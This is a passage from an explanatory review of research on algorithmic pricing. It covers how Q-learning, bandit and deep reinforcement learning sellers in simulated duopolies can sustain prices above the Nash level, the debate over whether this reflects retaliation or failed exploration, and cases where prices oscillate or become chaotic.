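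The proof also applies to the duopoly from the first section if each seller can charge only 3.33 (the Nash price) or 3.75. Each seller earns 22.2 if both charge the low price and 23.4 if both charge the high one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 23.6 and the more expensive one 21.9. Undercutting the high price raises a seller's profit from 23.4 to 23.6 at first. But the rival soon follows, and the undercutter's estimate of the profit from charging the low price drops from 23.6 to 22.2.

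When the sellers return to 3.75, each still estimates the profit from 3.33 at 22.2, which is what it earned in the price war. That is 1.22 below its estimate for 3.75, and one experiment by either seller is enough to start another war. During a war the gap is only 0.35, because each seller earned 21.9 the last time it tried 3.75 alone. Ending the war takes two simultaneous experiments, which under the logit rule are about as likely as one experiment across a gap of 0.69. Since 0.69 is less than 1.22, wars end more easily than they start, and the sellers spend nearly all their time at 3.75. In the duopoly, wars end more easily than they start for any high price below 4, but not for any above it.

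The exploration rule matters as much as the profits. If the learners experiment at a fixed rate, no matter how bad the alternative looks, a single experiment is always more likely than two at once. Waltman and Kaymak proved that the same learners settle at the low price under this rule.

### Identical learners in lockstep

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) uses an even simpler market. Two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2. The total number of units buyers purchase is 3 minus the lower price. They buy them all from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal.

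| Prices | Units sold | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 2 | 0.5 each | 1 each |
| Both charge 0.5 | 1.25 each | 0.625 each |
| One charges 0.5, the other 2 | 2.5 and 0 | 1.25 and 0 |

A price of 0.5 earns more whatever the rival does, so a seller that understood this market would never charge 2.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, studied sellers that use a multi-armed bandit algorithm, a standard method for balancing experiments with the use of what earlier experiments have found. Theirs is called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". It gives each price a score,

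average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the round and n is how often the seller has charged that price. The seller charges the price with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for prices with few trials, so the algorithm experiments without drawing random numbers, except to break ties.

Suppose sales contain no noise. UCB tries each price once in the first two rounds. If both sellers happen to try 2 in the same round and 0.5 in the other, each records a profit of 1 for the high price and 0.625 for the low one. Their records are now identical and their rule is deterministic, so they charge the same price as each other from round three on, and neither ever undercuts the other. The bonus makes them both return to 0.5 from time to time, but only in about 190 of the first million rounds.

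The sellers might instead try the two prices in opposite orders. Each then earns 1.25 at the low price and nothing at the high one, so each has found the gain from undercutting once. But their records are again identical, so they choose the same price as each other in every round from the third on. As they keep trying both prices, each seller's average profit falls from 1.25 toward 0.625 at the low price and rises from zero toward 1 at the high price. Hansen and colleagues proved that in both cases the share of rounds at the low price shrinks to zero.

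Noise in the sales data can stop sellers from experimenting in lockstep, because it makes their records differ. Hansen and colleagues simulated this with 91 possible prices, a Nash price of 0.4 and a monopoly price of 0.8, adding a random error to each round's profit. After two million rounds, prices were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash price when the error could be as large as 10 in either direction, and from the monopoly price when it was at most 0.1. Even the smaller error is large compared with the 0.144 a seller earns per round at the Nash price, so prices can apparently end up near the monopoly level even when the data are noisy.

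Two further simulations support this explanation. Prices were at the Nash level when both sellers used an algorithm that charged a random price in 1 percent of rounds, and at the monopoly level when one seller used UCB and the other copied its price immediately. Both results held at every noise level. Prices that move together produce the omitted-variable bias described in the previous section, even though these sellers do not fit a demand curve.

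Hansen and colleagues also examined 830 products on Amazon. The correlation between the top two sellers' prices tended to be close to either zero or one. Where demand varied least, judging by the flow of customer reviews, the top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers. This fits the mechanism, but the researchers had no data on the sellers' algorithms, sales or costs, so other explanations are possible.

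### Spontaneous coupling, round by round

Sellers that experiment at random and independently of one another can still miss the gain from undercutting. Banchio and Mantegazza show this for Q-learners that choose at random in a small, fixed share of rounds.

This example uses their two-price market, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on future profit. Both sellers have been charging 2 for a while, and each estimates its profit at that price as 1. Their estimates for 0.5 started at 0.625, left over from an earlier price war. Each time one seller tries 0.5 while the other charges 2, it earns 1.25, and its estimate for 0.5 moves a tenth of the way towards 1.25. Seller 2 has made four such experiments, and seller 1 is about to make its ninth. The table gives the estimates after each round, assuming neither seller experiments again after that.

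| Round | Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Seller 1's estimates for 2 and 0.5 | Seller 2's estimates for 2 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (experiment) | 2 | 1.00 and 1.01 | 0.90 and 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 and 1.03 | 0.81 and 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.81 and 0.82 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.81 and 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.81 and 0.84 |
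| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.92 | 0.81 and 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.89 | 0.81 and 0.80 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 and 0.89 | 0.83 and 0.80 |

The ninth experiment raises seller 1's estimate for a price of 0.5 above 1, so in round 2 it undercuts by choice. Seller 2 sells nothing for two rounds, so its estimate for 2 falls to 0.81 and it switches to 0.5. In the price war that follows, each earns 0.625 and both estimates for 0.5 decline. Seller 1 returns to 2 too early, in round 4, earns nothing and goes back to 0.5. By round 8 both sellers have a higher estimate for 2 than for 0.5, and they return to 2 together. Their estimates for 2 then rise back towards 1.

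A Q-learner revises only its estimate for the price it has just charged, so the estimates for 2 hardly change during the price war. They still mostly reflect rounds in which the rival also charged 2. Meanwhile, the estimates for 0.5 fall towards what that price earns when the rival also charges 0.5. Each seller ends up comparing 1 for charging 2 with about 0.625 for charging 0.5. In any single round, though, charging 0.5 earns 1.25 instead of 1 if the rival charges 2, and 0.625 instead of 0 if the rival charges 0.5.

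After round 8, seller 1 may need to try 0.5 up to four more times to start another price war. If it tries 0.5 by chance in one round in twenty, that could take 80 rounds, whereas this war lasted five. So the sellers charge 2 most of the time but never settle there, and the argument that learners must end up at the Nash price once they stop changing doesn't apply to them. Banchio and Mantegazza call the link between the two sets of estimates spontaneous coupling.

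More experimentation would weaken the link, but a great deal may be needed. Banchio and Mantegazza analyzed a game in which two players earn 3.6 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does, while a lone defector earns 3.8 and its partner 1.8. They derived that the players would have to choose at random in about two thirds of all rounds to rule out lasting cooperation. Studies of Q-learning usually set the rate of random choice at 10 percent or less. The derivation replaces random steps with smooth average motion and assumes that both players start with the same estimates. If their starting estimates differ, the motion is chaotic, although in simulations the players cooperated about as often as the formula predicts.

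Coupling also depends on slow learning. Waltman and Kaymak's proof that learners with a fixed rate of experimentation settle at the low price assumes a learning rate of 1, at which a single bad round wipes out a favourable estimate. They also ran simulations in which experimentation gradually faded. Each learner earned 9 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 10 and its partner nothing. At a learning rate of 1, none of the 50 runs ended in cooperation. At 0.2, 30 runs did, and at 0.05, 48 did. When they lowered the payoff from mutual cooperation to 6 and raised the payoff from mutual defection to 2, cooperation disappeared at every learning rate.

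### Updating the prices not charged

Coupling relies on stale estimates, so one remedy is to refresh them. After each round, a seller can calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's price and update all its estimates at once. In the two-price market, sellers that both charge 2 then update their estimate for 0.5 with a profit of 1.25 in every round, not just when they experiment. If that estimate starts at 0.625, they switch to 0.5 after nine rounds. From then on, they update their estimate for 2 with a profit of zero in every round, so that estimate falls and they never return to 2.

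Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, tested this remedy in a market with 100 possible prices. Two sellers offer the same product at a cost of 2 per unit, and the cheaper seller gets the whole market if its price is at most 10. The monopoly price is 10. Prices move in steps of 0.1, so the Nash price is either 2.03 or 2.13. The sellers don't remember past prices and put no weight on future profit. Asker and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each updating method.

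| What a seller updates | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10 |
| All prices, knowing demand and the rival's price | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Other prices where possible, knowing only that demand slopes down | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

With full updating, prices settled after about 105 rounds. When sellers updated only the price they had charged, prices took up to 4,600 rounds to settle, and the median price corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.79.

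Each seller starts with profit estimates between 10 and 20 for every price, above the highest profit it could earn. Each price it tries therefore earns less than estimated, and it moves on to another, never experimenting at random. In one run that Asker and colleagues traced, the sellers happened to charge the same price in 22 rounds before they locked in at 8.89 in round 1,645, each earning 3.45 per round from then on. A seller that cut its price by one step would have earned 6.79, but each had already lowered its estimates for the lower prices in rounds when its rival charged the same or less. Those estimates were now below 3.45, so neither seller had reason to try the lower prices again.

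The third method needs only the seller's own sales, while full updating requires a seller to know the demand equation and its rival's price. A seller that sold 1 unit at some price would have sold at most 1 unit at a higher price and at least 1 at a lower one, so it corrects any estimate that contradicts this. These corrections removed most of the overcharge, chiefly because they stopped sellers from keeping inflated estimates for high prices.

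This simpler rule may help less where products differ. In the duopoly, a seller sells 5 units when it and its rival both charge 5. It can infer from the rule that it would also sell at least 5 units at 3.75, for a profit of at least 18.8, but it can't infer that the profit would actually be 28.1.

In a longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes proved that full updating leads to Nash prices under quite general demand, provided the sellers count only current profit. They also studied sellers that update their estimate only for the price they charged. Letting these sellers experiment at random for twice as long as they normally take to settle lowered prices only a little. They doubt that real pricing software ignores prices it has not charged, because even a simple shopkeeper draws conclusions about other prices from today's sales. They think actual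 algorithms lie between the two extremes, depending on a firm's data and how much it invests in design.

### Which learners reach the Nash price?

Several common algorithms don't miss the gain from undercutting, even though they are told nothing about demand or rivals. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) proved this for mean-based algorithms in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*. Such an algorithm almost never charges a price if another price would have earned clearly more on average over all past rounds, including rounds in which the seller charged something else.

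A seller can estimate that average from its own profits alone. Exp3, the best-known mean-based algorithm for sellers with so little information, divides each profit by the probability of choosing the price that earned it. The profit from a price it charges one time in twenty is therefore multiplied by twenty. This makes up for infrequent trials, which keep estimates stale under Q-learning. Banchio and Mantegazza similarly proved that, in games where one price is best whatever rivals do, coupling cannot keep a learner from that price if it updates its estimates for all prices at the same average speed.

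Bichler and colleagues' proof works by elimination, as the duopoly illustrates. Suppose neither seller charges more than 5. The best reply to any rival price between 0 and 5 lies between 2.5 and 3.75, so prices outside that range do worse on average than the nearer end of it, and both sellers eventually drop them. The best reply to a price between 2.5 and 3.75 lies between 3.13 and 3.44, so the range shrinks again and keeps closing in on 3.33. When prices come in steps, the sellers end at the Nash price or one next to it. The result holds for three standard models of demand, with noisy profits, and even if sellers enter the market at different times.

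The proof does not show how fast the algorithms learn, and Bichler and colleagues consider the mean-based versions of Exp3 too slow for practical use. They also simulated four faster algorithms that the proof does not cover, in duopolies with 21 possible prices and 250,000 rounds. These were UCB, a quicker variant of Exp3, a bandit with a fixed rate of random experiments, and Thompson sampling, which picks each price with the probability that it is the best one. Only UCB playing against itself produced high prices, and its results varied widely from run to run. When two different algorithms competed, prices always ended close to the Nash level. In a separate test, Q-learners overcharged when they faced copies of themselves.

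These results suggest that the high prices are fragile, because they mostly require sellers to run the same algorithm with the same settings. This is less reassuring if many sellers buy their software from one supplier. The findings on random experiments are hard to reconcile. A fixed rate of experimentation led to Nash prices in the simulations of both Hansen and colleagues and Bichler and colleagues, but did not prevent coupling among Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners. Hansen and colleagues' algorithm weights all past profits equally, while Q-learning gives more weight to recent ones. That may explain the different results, but the markets also differ, so the cause is uncertain.

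Adding sellers usually brings prices down. Asker and colleagues found that five sellers showed little tendency to settle above the competitive level, even when they updated only their estimate for the price they had charged. Bichler and colleagues found that the UCB effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. Waltman and Kaymak's firms are the exception, since six of them without memory produced 22.6 units in total, far below the Nash output of 30.9. Waltman and Kaymak note that in laboratory versions of this market, by contrast, groups of more than two people usually produce close to the Nash output.

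## Do learners that can see past prices learn to punish price cuts?

Most sellers in the previous section kept no record of earlier prices. A seller that sees last round's prices can use a reward-punishment scheme, keeping its price high as long as its rival does and retaliating when the rival undercuts it.

Suppose both sellers in the duopoly charge 5 and earn 25 each. A seller that undercuts to 3.75 gains 3.1 in that round. If its rival then charges the Nash price for two rounds before returning to 5, the undercutter earns at most 22.2 in each of those rounds, at least 2.8 less than before. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two losses together are worth at least 5.1 at the time of the cut, which is more than the 3.1 gained. This punishment deters undercutting only if sellers remember past prices, so that they can retaliate, and value future profit, since otherwise they would undercut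 anyway.

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues, who take this usage from the economist Joseph Harrington, argue that firms would soon drop an algorithm that grossly failed to maximise profit, so high prices caused by such a failure would hardly concern competition authorities. High prices sustained by retaliation are more stable, because each seller is already doing the best it can against the other. Whether the law would treat such a scheme as an agreement is a separate question.

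### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues simulated two identical sellers with a cost of 1 per unit and a standard "logit" model of demand, in which seller 1 sells

q1 = e^(4(2 − p1)) / (e^(4(2 − p1)) + e^(4(2 − p2)) + 1)

This is seller 1's share of all potential buyers, and the 1 in the denominator represents those who buy from neither seller. The Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925.

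Each seller was a Q-learner that chose among 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a memory of one round. It began by choosing prices at random, and the share of random choices then fell slowly. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, that share was still about 2 percent after a million rounds.

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed of fading, running 1,000 sessions for each. They treated a session as converged once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 possible situations for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions converged, taking between about 400,000 and several million rounds. Across the combinations, the average profit index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. The table shows how the index varied when they changed one feature of the main setting at a time.

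| Market | Average profit index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 0.76 |
| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

The index may fall with more sellers partly because each seller learns less well. With four sellers, each seller's table has more than 750,000 entries, over 200 times as many as with two, so the same amount of experimenting covers a smaller share of it. When three sellers experimented more and learned more gradually, the index rose to about 0.75.

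Memory and foresight both helped keep prices high. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the index to 0.16, of which the coarse menu of prices could account for about 0.12. Sellers without memory also charged close to the Nash price. Both results are what one would expect if high prices depended on retaliation. In Waltman and Kaymak's Cournot market, by contrast, sellers without memory did well.

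### The forced price cut

To see how sellers responded to undercutting, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair had converged, then forced one seller to cut its price for one round to the best reply to its rival's price. After that, both sellers followed their learned rules again. On average, the rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds.

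For example, in sessions where both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and typically cost the undercutter 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit. Retaliation was harsher in settings where profits were higher.

The researchers considered whether prices might be drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance. They thought this unlikely because, after a small forced cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them. Further cuts would be expected if the sellers were punishing the first one, but not if prices were drifting back. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned a reward-punishment scheme by trial and error, without communicating or being instructed to collude.

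### What the forced cut can miss

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute that conclusion. They reduced the market to two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price. With one round of memory there are then only 256 possible pairs of pricing rules, few enough to check every one.

Two kinds of reward-punishment scheme can persist in this small market. Under "grim trigger", a seller charges the high price until someone cuts and the low price forever after. Under "win-stay, lose-shift", it charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last round and the low price otherwise, so a cut leads to one round of low prices before both return to the high price. In 1,000 simulations, 41 percent of pairs ended with win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4 percent with grim trigger. More than half ended with rules that were not an equilibrium of any kind. Both sellers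 charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so a large share of the high prices occurred without either scheme.

den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of rules that passes the forced-cut test without being a stable scheme. Their example carries over to the duopoly if each seller can charge only 5 or 3. Both earn 25 at the high price and 21 at the low one, while a seller that undercuts alone earns 27. Suppose seller 2 charges 3 only in the round after seller 1 has undercut it, and seller 1 charges 3 only in the round after it has itself undercut seller 2. If an experimenter forces seller 1 to cut, it gains 2, both sellers charge 3 in the next round, seller 1 loses 4, and both return to 5. This looks like punishment. But seller 1 never retaliates, so seller 2 could charge 3 in every round and earn 27 indefinitely.

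Forcing seller 2 to cut as well would expose this pair, but the example still shows that one unprofitable cut is weak evidence about a whole rule. den Boer and colleagues ask researchers to define a reward-punishment scheme formally, to count how many sessions meet the definition instead of averaging across them, and to test permanent price cuts and price rises too. They could not repeat their exhaustive check for 15 prices, because the number of possible pairs of rules then has 530 digits.

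### The 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, carried out much of this programme with 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market, switched learning off and examined each pair's final rules directly. The average price index was 0.67, which in the duopoly corresponds to a profit index of 0.89 and is compatible with the 2020 profit index of 0.85.

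The forced-cut pattern appeared again. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 1,006. The pattern therefore did not come from averaging over very different sessions.

The researchers then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival again cut its price, from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices again returned to their earlier level. Epivent and Lambin had already found, in the same market, that price rises set off the same price wars as cuts. A seller trying to keep prices high would seem to have little reason to punish a rise.

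To explain this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced where each pair's rules led from all 225 possible situations. In 914 pairs, every situation led to the same final price or cycle, so the pair would return to it after any price cut or rise. Pairs of tables filled with random numbers also returned in 70 percent of trials, but took about 14 rounds on average, compared with five for the trained pairs. Some of what looks like forgiveness after a punishment therefore arises with most pairs of fixed rules on a small grid of prices.

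Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same result in 2020. In 92 percent of their sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from every possible starting point. They took this as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation after any disruption.

Returning to the high price from every situation does not favour either reading. Two sellers that both follow win-stay, lose-shift also do this, and their scheme is a real deterrent if they care enough about the future. The response to price rises does not settle the matter either, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the usual price. It matters more whether a seller could increase its earnings by departing from that price.

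### When a longer deviation pays

A single forced price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of the audited pairs, close to the 2020 result. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated each seller's best plan against its partner's fixed rule. They used dynamic programming, a standard method that gives the exact answer here because the partner's rule is known and there are only 225 situations. The best plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already following a best plan, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

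In the duopoly, a price cut can lose money in the forced-cut test even though a seller that planned ahead would profit from it. Suppose both sellers charge 5 and seller 1 cuts to 3.75, gaining 3.1. Seller 2 retaliates mildly, charging 4.25 for one round, and then returns to 5 whatever seller 1 does. In the test, seller 1's own table sets its price in the retaliation round. If seller 1 has little experience of that situation, the table may give a poor price, such as 2, which earns only 20.5 and makes the cut look unprofitable. A seller that planned both rounds would charge 3.5 instead and earn 25.4, so it would gain from the cut and lose nothing afterwards. The loss in the test comes mainly from seller 1's own mistake, but effective retaliation could produce the same result.

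Lopes de Moraes and De Losso give a similar explanation for the trained sellers. As random choices fade, the sellers visit fewer situations, so their table entries for the rest are based on little or no experience. The researchers also paired each trained seller with a program that charged a high price until its opponent cut its price, then charged the Nash price forever. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the trained sellers had undercut the program and lost the high profits they could have kept earning. The researchers could write working punishment rules by hand in a table of the same size, so the table itself did not prevent the sellers from punishing price cuts.

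One conflict with the 2020 paper remains. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of the sessions in their main setting, each seller's rule was a best response to the other's at the prices they actually charged. The average loss from not responding optimally was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 2020 calculation covered only cases where a seller changes its price for one round and then returns to the learned rule. If so, both results can be right. But Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as a best response to the rival's final strategy. If they computed a full best response, the results are hard to reconcile.

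Differences in training explain at most part of the gap. The audit trained its pairs for a fixed two million rounds, restarting from random prices every 10,000 rounds. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without restarts, using the 2020 stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but they make it unlikely that the gain would disappear under the original conditions.

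### What happens when sellers change partners

Calvano and colleagues matched trained sellers with sellers from other sessions, turning experimentation off but letting learning continue. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, and they described coordination as "almost completely pair-specific". The index then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the time the first round of training took.

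With learning switched off, sellers do not recover from being paired with new partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso formed 2,000 random new pairs from their frozen sellers, and the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The index was about the same, 0.138, when they paired sellers whose former partners had settled on the same price. A shared price was therefore not enough, because sellers also needed compatible responses to all the situations that could lead back to that price. Only sellers that had trained together had those responses.

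Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) had found a similar result in a version of this market with 20 prices. When they re-paired frozen sellers from sessions that differed only in their random numbers, prices fell on average to the Nash level. They attributed this to overfitting, in which a learner adapts so closely to its training conditions that it fails elsewhere. But when each seller could see only its own last price, prices stayed high after re-pairing. A frozen seller with only this information cannot detect a rival's price cut, so retaliation cannot explain those high prices.

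The collapse after re-pairing is consistent with retaliation between sellers that trained together, because a punishment rule fitted to one partner could fail against another. It also suggests that a firm cannot train such an algorithm in private, release it against an unfamiliar competitor and expect high prices from the start.

### Would a firm choose such an algorithm?

den Boer and colleagues also object that the high prices arrive too late to matter to the sellers in the simulation. At a discount factor of 0.95, all profits after round 165 together make up less than 0.1 percent of a seller's total discounted profit. Convergence takes at least 2,400 times as long. In the first 165 rounds the sellers choose nearly every price at random, so their early profits depend on the menu of prices that the researchers gave them. The average price on that menu is about 1.70, well above the Nash price.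 On a menu centred on the Nash price, random pricing earns 22 percent less than the Nash profit.

A more patient firm would care about later rounds, but den Boer and colleagues found that in the two-price market, the share of pairs that learned a reward-punishment scheme fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1. A patient firm facing a Q-learner would also earn more by switching from Q-learning to Exp3, the bandit algorithm described in the previous section. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each achieved a profit index of 0.49, measured over all discounted profits from the first round on. If one of them switched to Exp3, its index rose to 0.62 and its rival's fell to 0.26. If both switched, both would earn less than if they had kept Q-learning.

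The simulated sellers also start at the same moment with the same learning rate, schedule of experiments and menu of prices. Their initial profit estimates are ones a real firm could calculate only if it already knew demand. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much synchronisation suggests firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to achieve it. That may go too far, since firms that buy the same software could end up with many of the same settings by default. But the settings do affect prices and profits. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) gave two Q-learners different learning rates, and the faster one charged less and earned more, especially when the rates were far apart.

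In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied the choice of algorithm directly. They trained 1,000 Q-learners in pairs and sorted them by how well they had cooperated with their training partners and how well they withstood an opponent that exploited them. Each firm then chose a type of trained seller and a learning rate from a list of ten options. The two sellers, which had not trained together, kept learning as they played 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

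In an equilibrium, neither firm would gain by choosing a different option. When both sellers had a cost of 1, one equilibrium led to a profit index of about 0.7 and another to about 0.5. Firms that choose sensibly from this list can therefore reach high prices within months, which weakens den Boer and colleagues' objection about time. However, every option on the list is a form of Q-learning, so the result does not show that firms would prefer these sellers to Exp3. The result also relies on sellers starting with optimistic estimates, as if high prices will last. More pessimistic estimates led to lower prices.

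When the firms' costs were 1 and 0.8, high prices did not persist. The low-cost firm did better with sellers that had learned to compete. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 0.76 when one firm's cost was half the other's, but they gave both firms the same algorithm and did not let them choose. Luo and colleagues also found no credible threats among their trained pairs, meaning no retaliation that would have served the retaliating seller's own interest. This finding supports the audit's view of why prices stay high, even though their study shows that sensible choices can produce high prices.

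### Faster learners

Calvano and colleagues expected more advanced algorithms to learn faster. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) applied one such method, soft actor-critic, to the same market. One network estimates the long-run value of each price, and another sets the price, which can be any number in the permitted range.

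After 50,000 rounds, the average profit index over 100 runs was about 0.3, and individual runs ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. This is faster than Q-learning, but 50,000 hourly price changes would still take almost six years. The profits are also lower than two sellers would earn on average by choosing prices at random from the same range.

Frick applied the forced-cut test to both sellers in each run, and the cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases. In those cases the rival retaliated for one round, and prices then rose gradually. When the cut was profitable, the gain was usually at most a few hundredths of a percent. An unprofitable cut is a sign of punishment only when prices are high, because at the Nash price a cut loses money even if nobody retaliates. This makes the 36 percent hard to interpret, since the share was 41 percent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the Nash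 level. With three sellers, the average profit index was about 0.25, and 30 percent of cuts were unprofitable.

Deng and colleagues compared Q-learning with two deep methods in the logit market, restricting all three to 15 prices. Over 20 runs, Q-learners reached an average profit index of about 0.6. Deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the values that Q-learning keeps in a table, reached about 0.1. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the pricing rule directly in small steps, stayed near zero. When deep learners competed with trained Q-learners, the deep learners quickly earned more. Pairing the two deep methods with each other made high prices less likely.

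Frick found the opposite for PPO. The profit index exceeded 0.8 within about 5,000 rounds because the sellers charged high prices whatever their rivals did. They did not punish price cuts, so a rival could have profited by undercutting them. One possible reason for the different results is that Frick's sellers could charge any price in the range, whereas Deng and colleagues' could not, but the two implementations may differ in other ways. We cannot yet predict whether a seller's prices will be high just from knowing that it uses deep learning, or even which method it uses.

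### Why do the high prices last?

According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (Calvano and colleagues, 2023) calls high prices spurious if they last only because sellers have not recognised the gain from undercutting. This can happen when learners start with inflated profit estimates. Calvano and colleagues class the prices in their 2020 experiment as genuine collusion because the sellers retaliate against a forced price cut and because prices fall when sellers care less about the future.

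The second reason is harder for critics to answer, because sellers that had merely overlooked the gain from undercutting would have no obvious reason to charge less when they became less patient. But the evidence is confounded. Calvano and colleagues noted in 2020 that lowering the discount factor to make sellers less patient also makes Q-learners update faster in effect, which can impair learning.

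Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reply that the deterrence works against a one-round price cut but not against the most profitable plan. They think prices stay high because the sellers never try the plans that would earn them more. They suggest that the sellers may reach this state through spontaneous coupling, the link between learners' estimates described in the previous section.

The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Once random choices have become rare, a Q-learner mostly departs from its rule for one round at a time, then returns to it. The forced-cut test reproduces this kind of departure, which usually loses money. Retaliation could therefore help to keep prices high between two such learners, even if it would not stop a seller that planned several rounds ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not deny that retaliation may have a stabilising effect against simple deviations.

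Both sides accept that identical Q-learners in this simulated market usually end up charging well above the Nash price. They disagree about whether retaliation keeps prices high or whether the learners have stopped exploring better strategies. If retaliation is the reason, high prices should survive when one firm installs a better algorithm. If the learners have stopped exploring, that firm could profit by undercutting, and the high prices would probably not last.

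## When do prices fail to settle at all?

Most of the sellers described so far end up at or near a steady price, even if it is the wrong one. Other sellers' prices keep swinging or jumping for as long as the programs run. These prices can average out at the Nash level without staying there.

### Overshooting in the duopoly

In the first section, two sellers followed the slope of their own profit with a step size of 0.1 and moved smoothly from 5 to the Nash price. Larger steps change the outcome. Let e1 and e2 be the distances of the two prices from 3.33. With a step size of d, seller 1's update is

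new e1 = e1 + d × (−4e1 + e2)

and seller 2's is the same with the roles swapped. If both prices are off by the same amount, each error is multiplied by 1 − 3d. If one price is too high and the other too low by the same amount, each error is multiplied by 1 − 5d. Any pair of errors is a sum of a joint part and an opposite part, so prices settle only if both factors lie between −1 and 1. The joint part allows steps up to 0.67, but the opposite part allows them only up to 0.4.

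At a step size of 0.5, two sellers that both start at a price of 5 move to 2.5, 3.75 and 3.13, and eventually settle. But if one starts 0.1 above the Nash price and the other 0.1 below it, the gap between them grows by half every round, and after nine rounds the rule gives one of them a negative price. When seller 1's price is too high and seller 2's is too low, seller 1 cuts its price further because its rival's is low, while seller 2 raises its price further because its rival's is high. If the rival's price stayed fixed, each round would multiply a seller's distance from its best price by 1 − 4d, where d is the step size, and prices would settle at any step below 0.5. A step of 0.45 therefore works against a fixed rival but fails against one that is learning in the same way, which is a simple example of non-stationarity.

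A step of 0.25 takes a seller exactly to its best reply, so a step of 0.4 takes it 1.6 times as far. A seller that knew its best reply wouldn't overshoot like this, but one that knows only the slope of its profit could, because the safe step depends on demand. Suppose the products were closer substitutes, so that a price rise of 1 lost ten sales, nine of them to the rival. The limit would then fall from 0.4 to 0.069, and a step of 0.1, previously harmless, would make prices diverge. Light and Wang prove that their sellers converge under a related condition, that each seller's own price affects its demand strongly enough relative to the combined effect of its rivals' prices.

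Overshooting can happen without rivals, though rivals make it worse. *Complex dynamics of knowledgeable monopoly models with gradient mechanisms* (2023) proves that a monopolist that follows its profit slope can behave chaotically if it adjusts too fast.

### Chaos in quantity competition

Demand in the duopoly is a straight line, so oversized steps make prices explode. With curved demand, the swings can stay within limits and yet never repeat. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, proved this for a Cournot market in which buyers always spend a total of 1, so the price is 1 divided by total output. If two sellers have a cost of 1 per unit and both produce x, a gradient step of size h gives

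new x = x + h × (1/(4x) − 1)

In equilibrium, each seller produces 0.25 and the price is 2. Near this equilibrium, each round multiplies output's distance from it by 1 − 4h, so output settles only if h is below 0.5. The table shows one seller's output, and the other's is identical.

| Round | h = 0.4, start 0.300 | h = 0.6, start 0.300 | h = 0.9, start 0.300 | h = 0.9, start 0.301 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
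| 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
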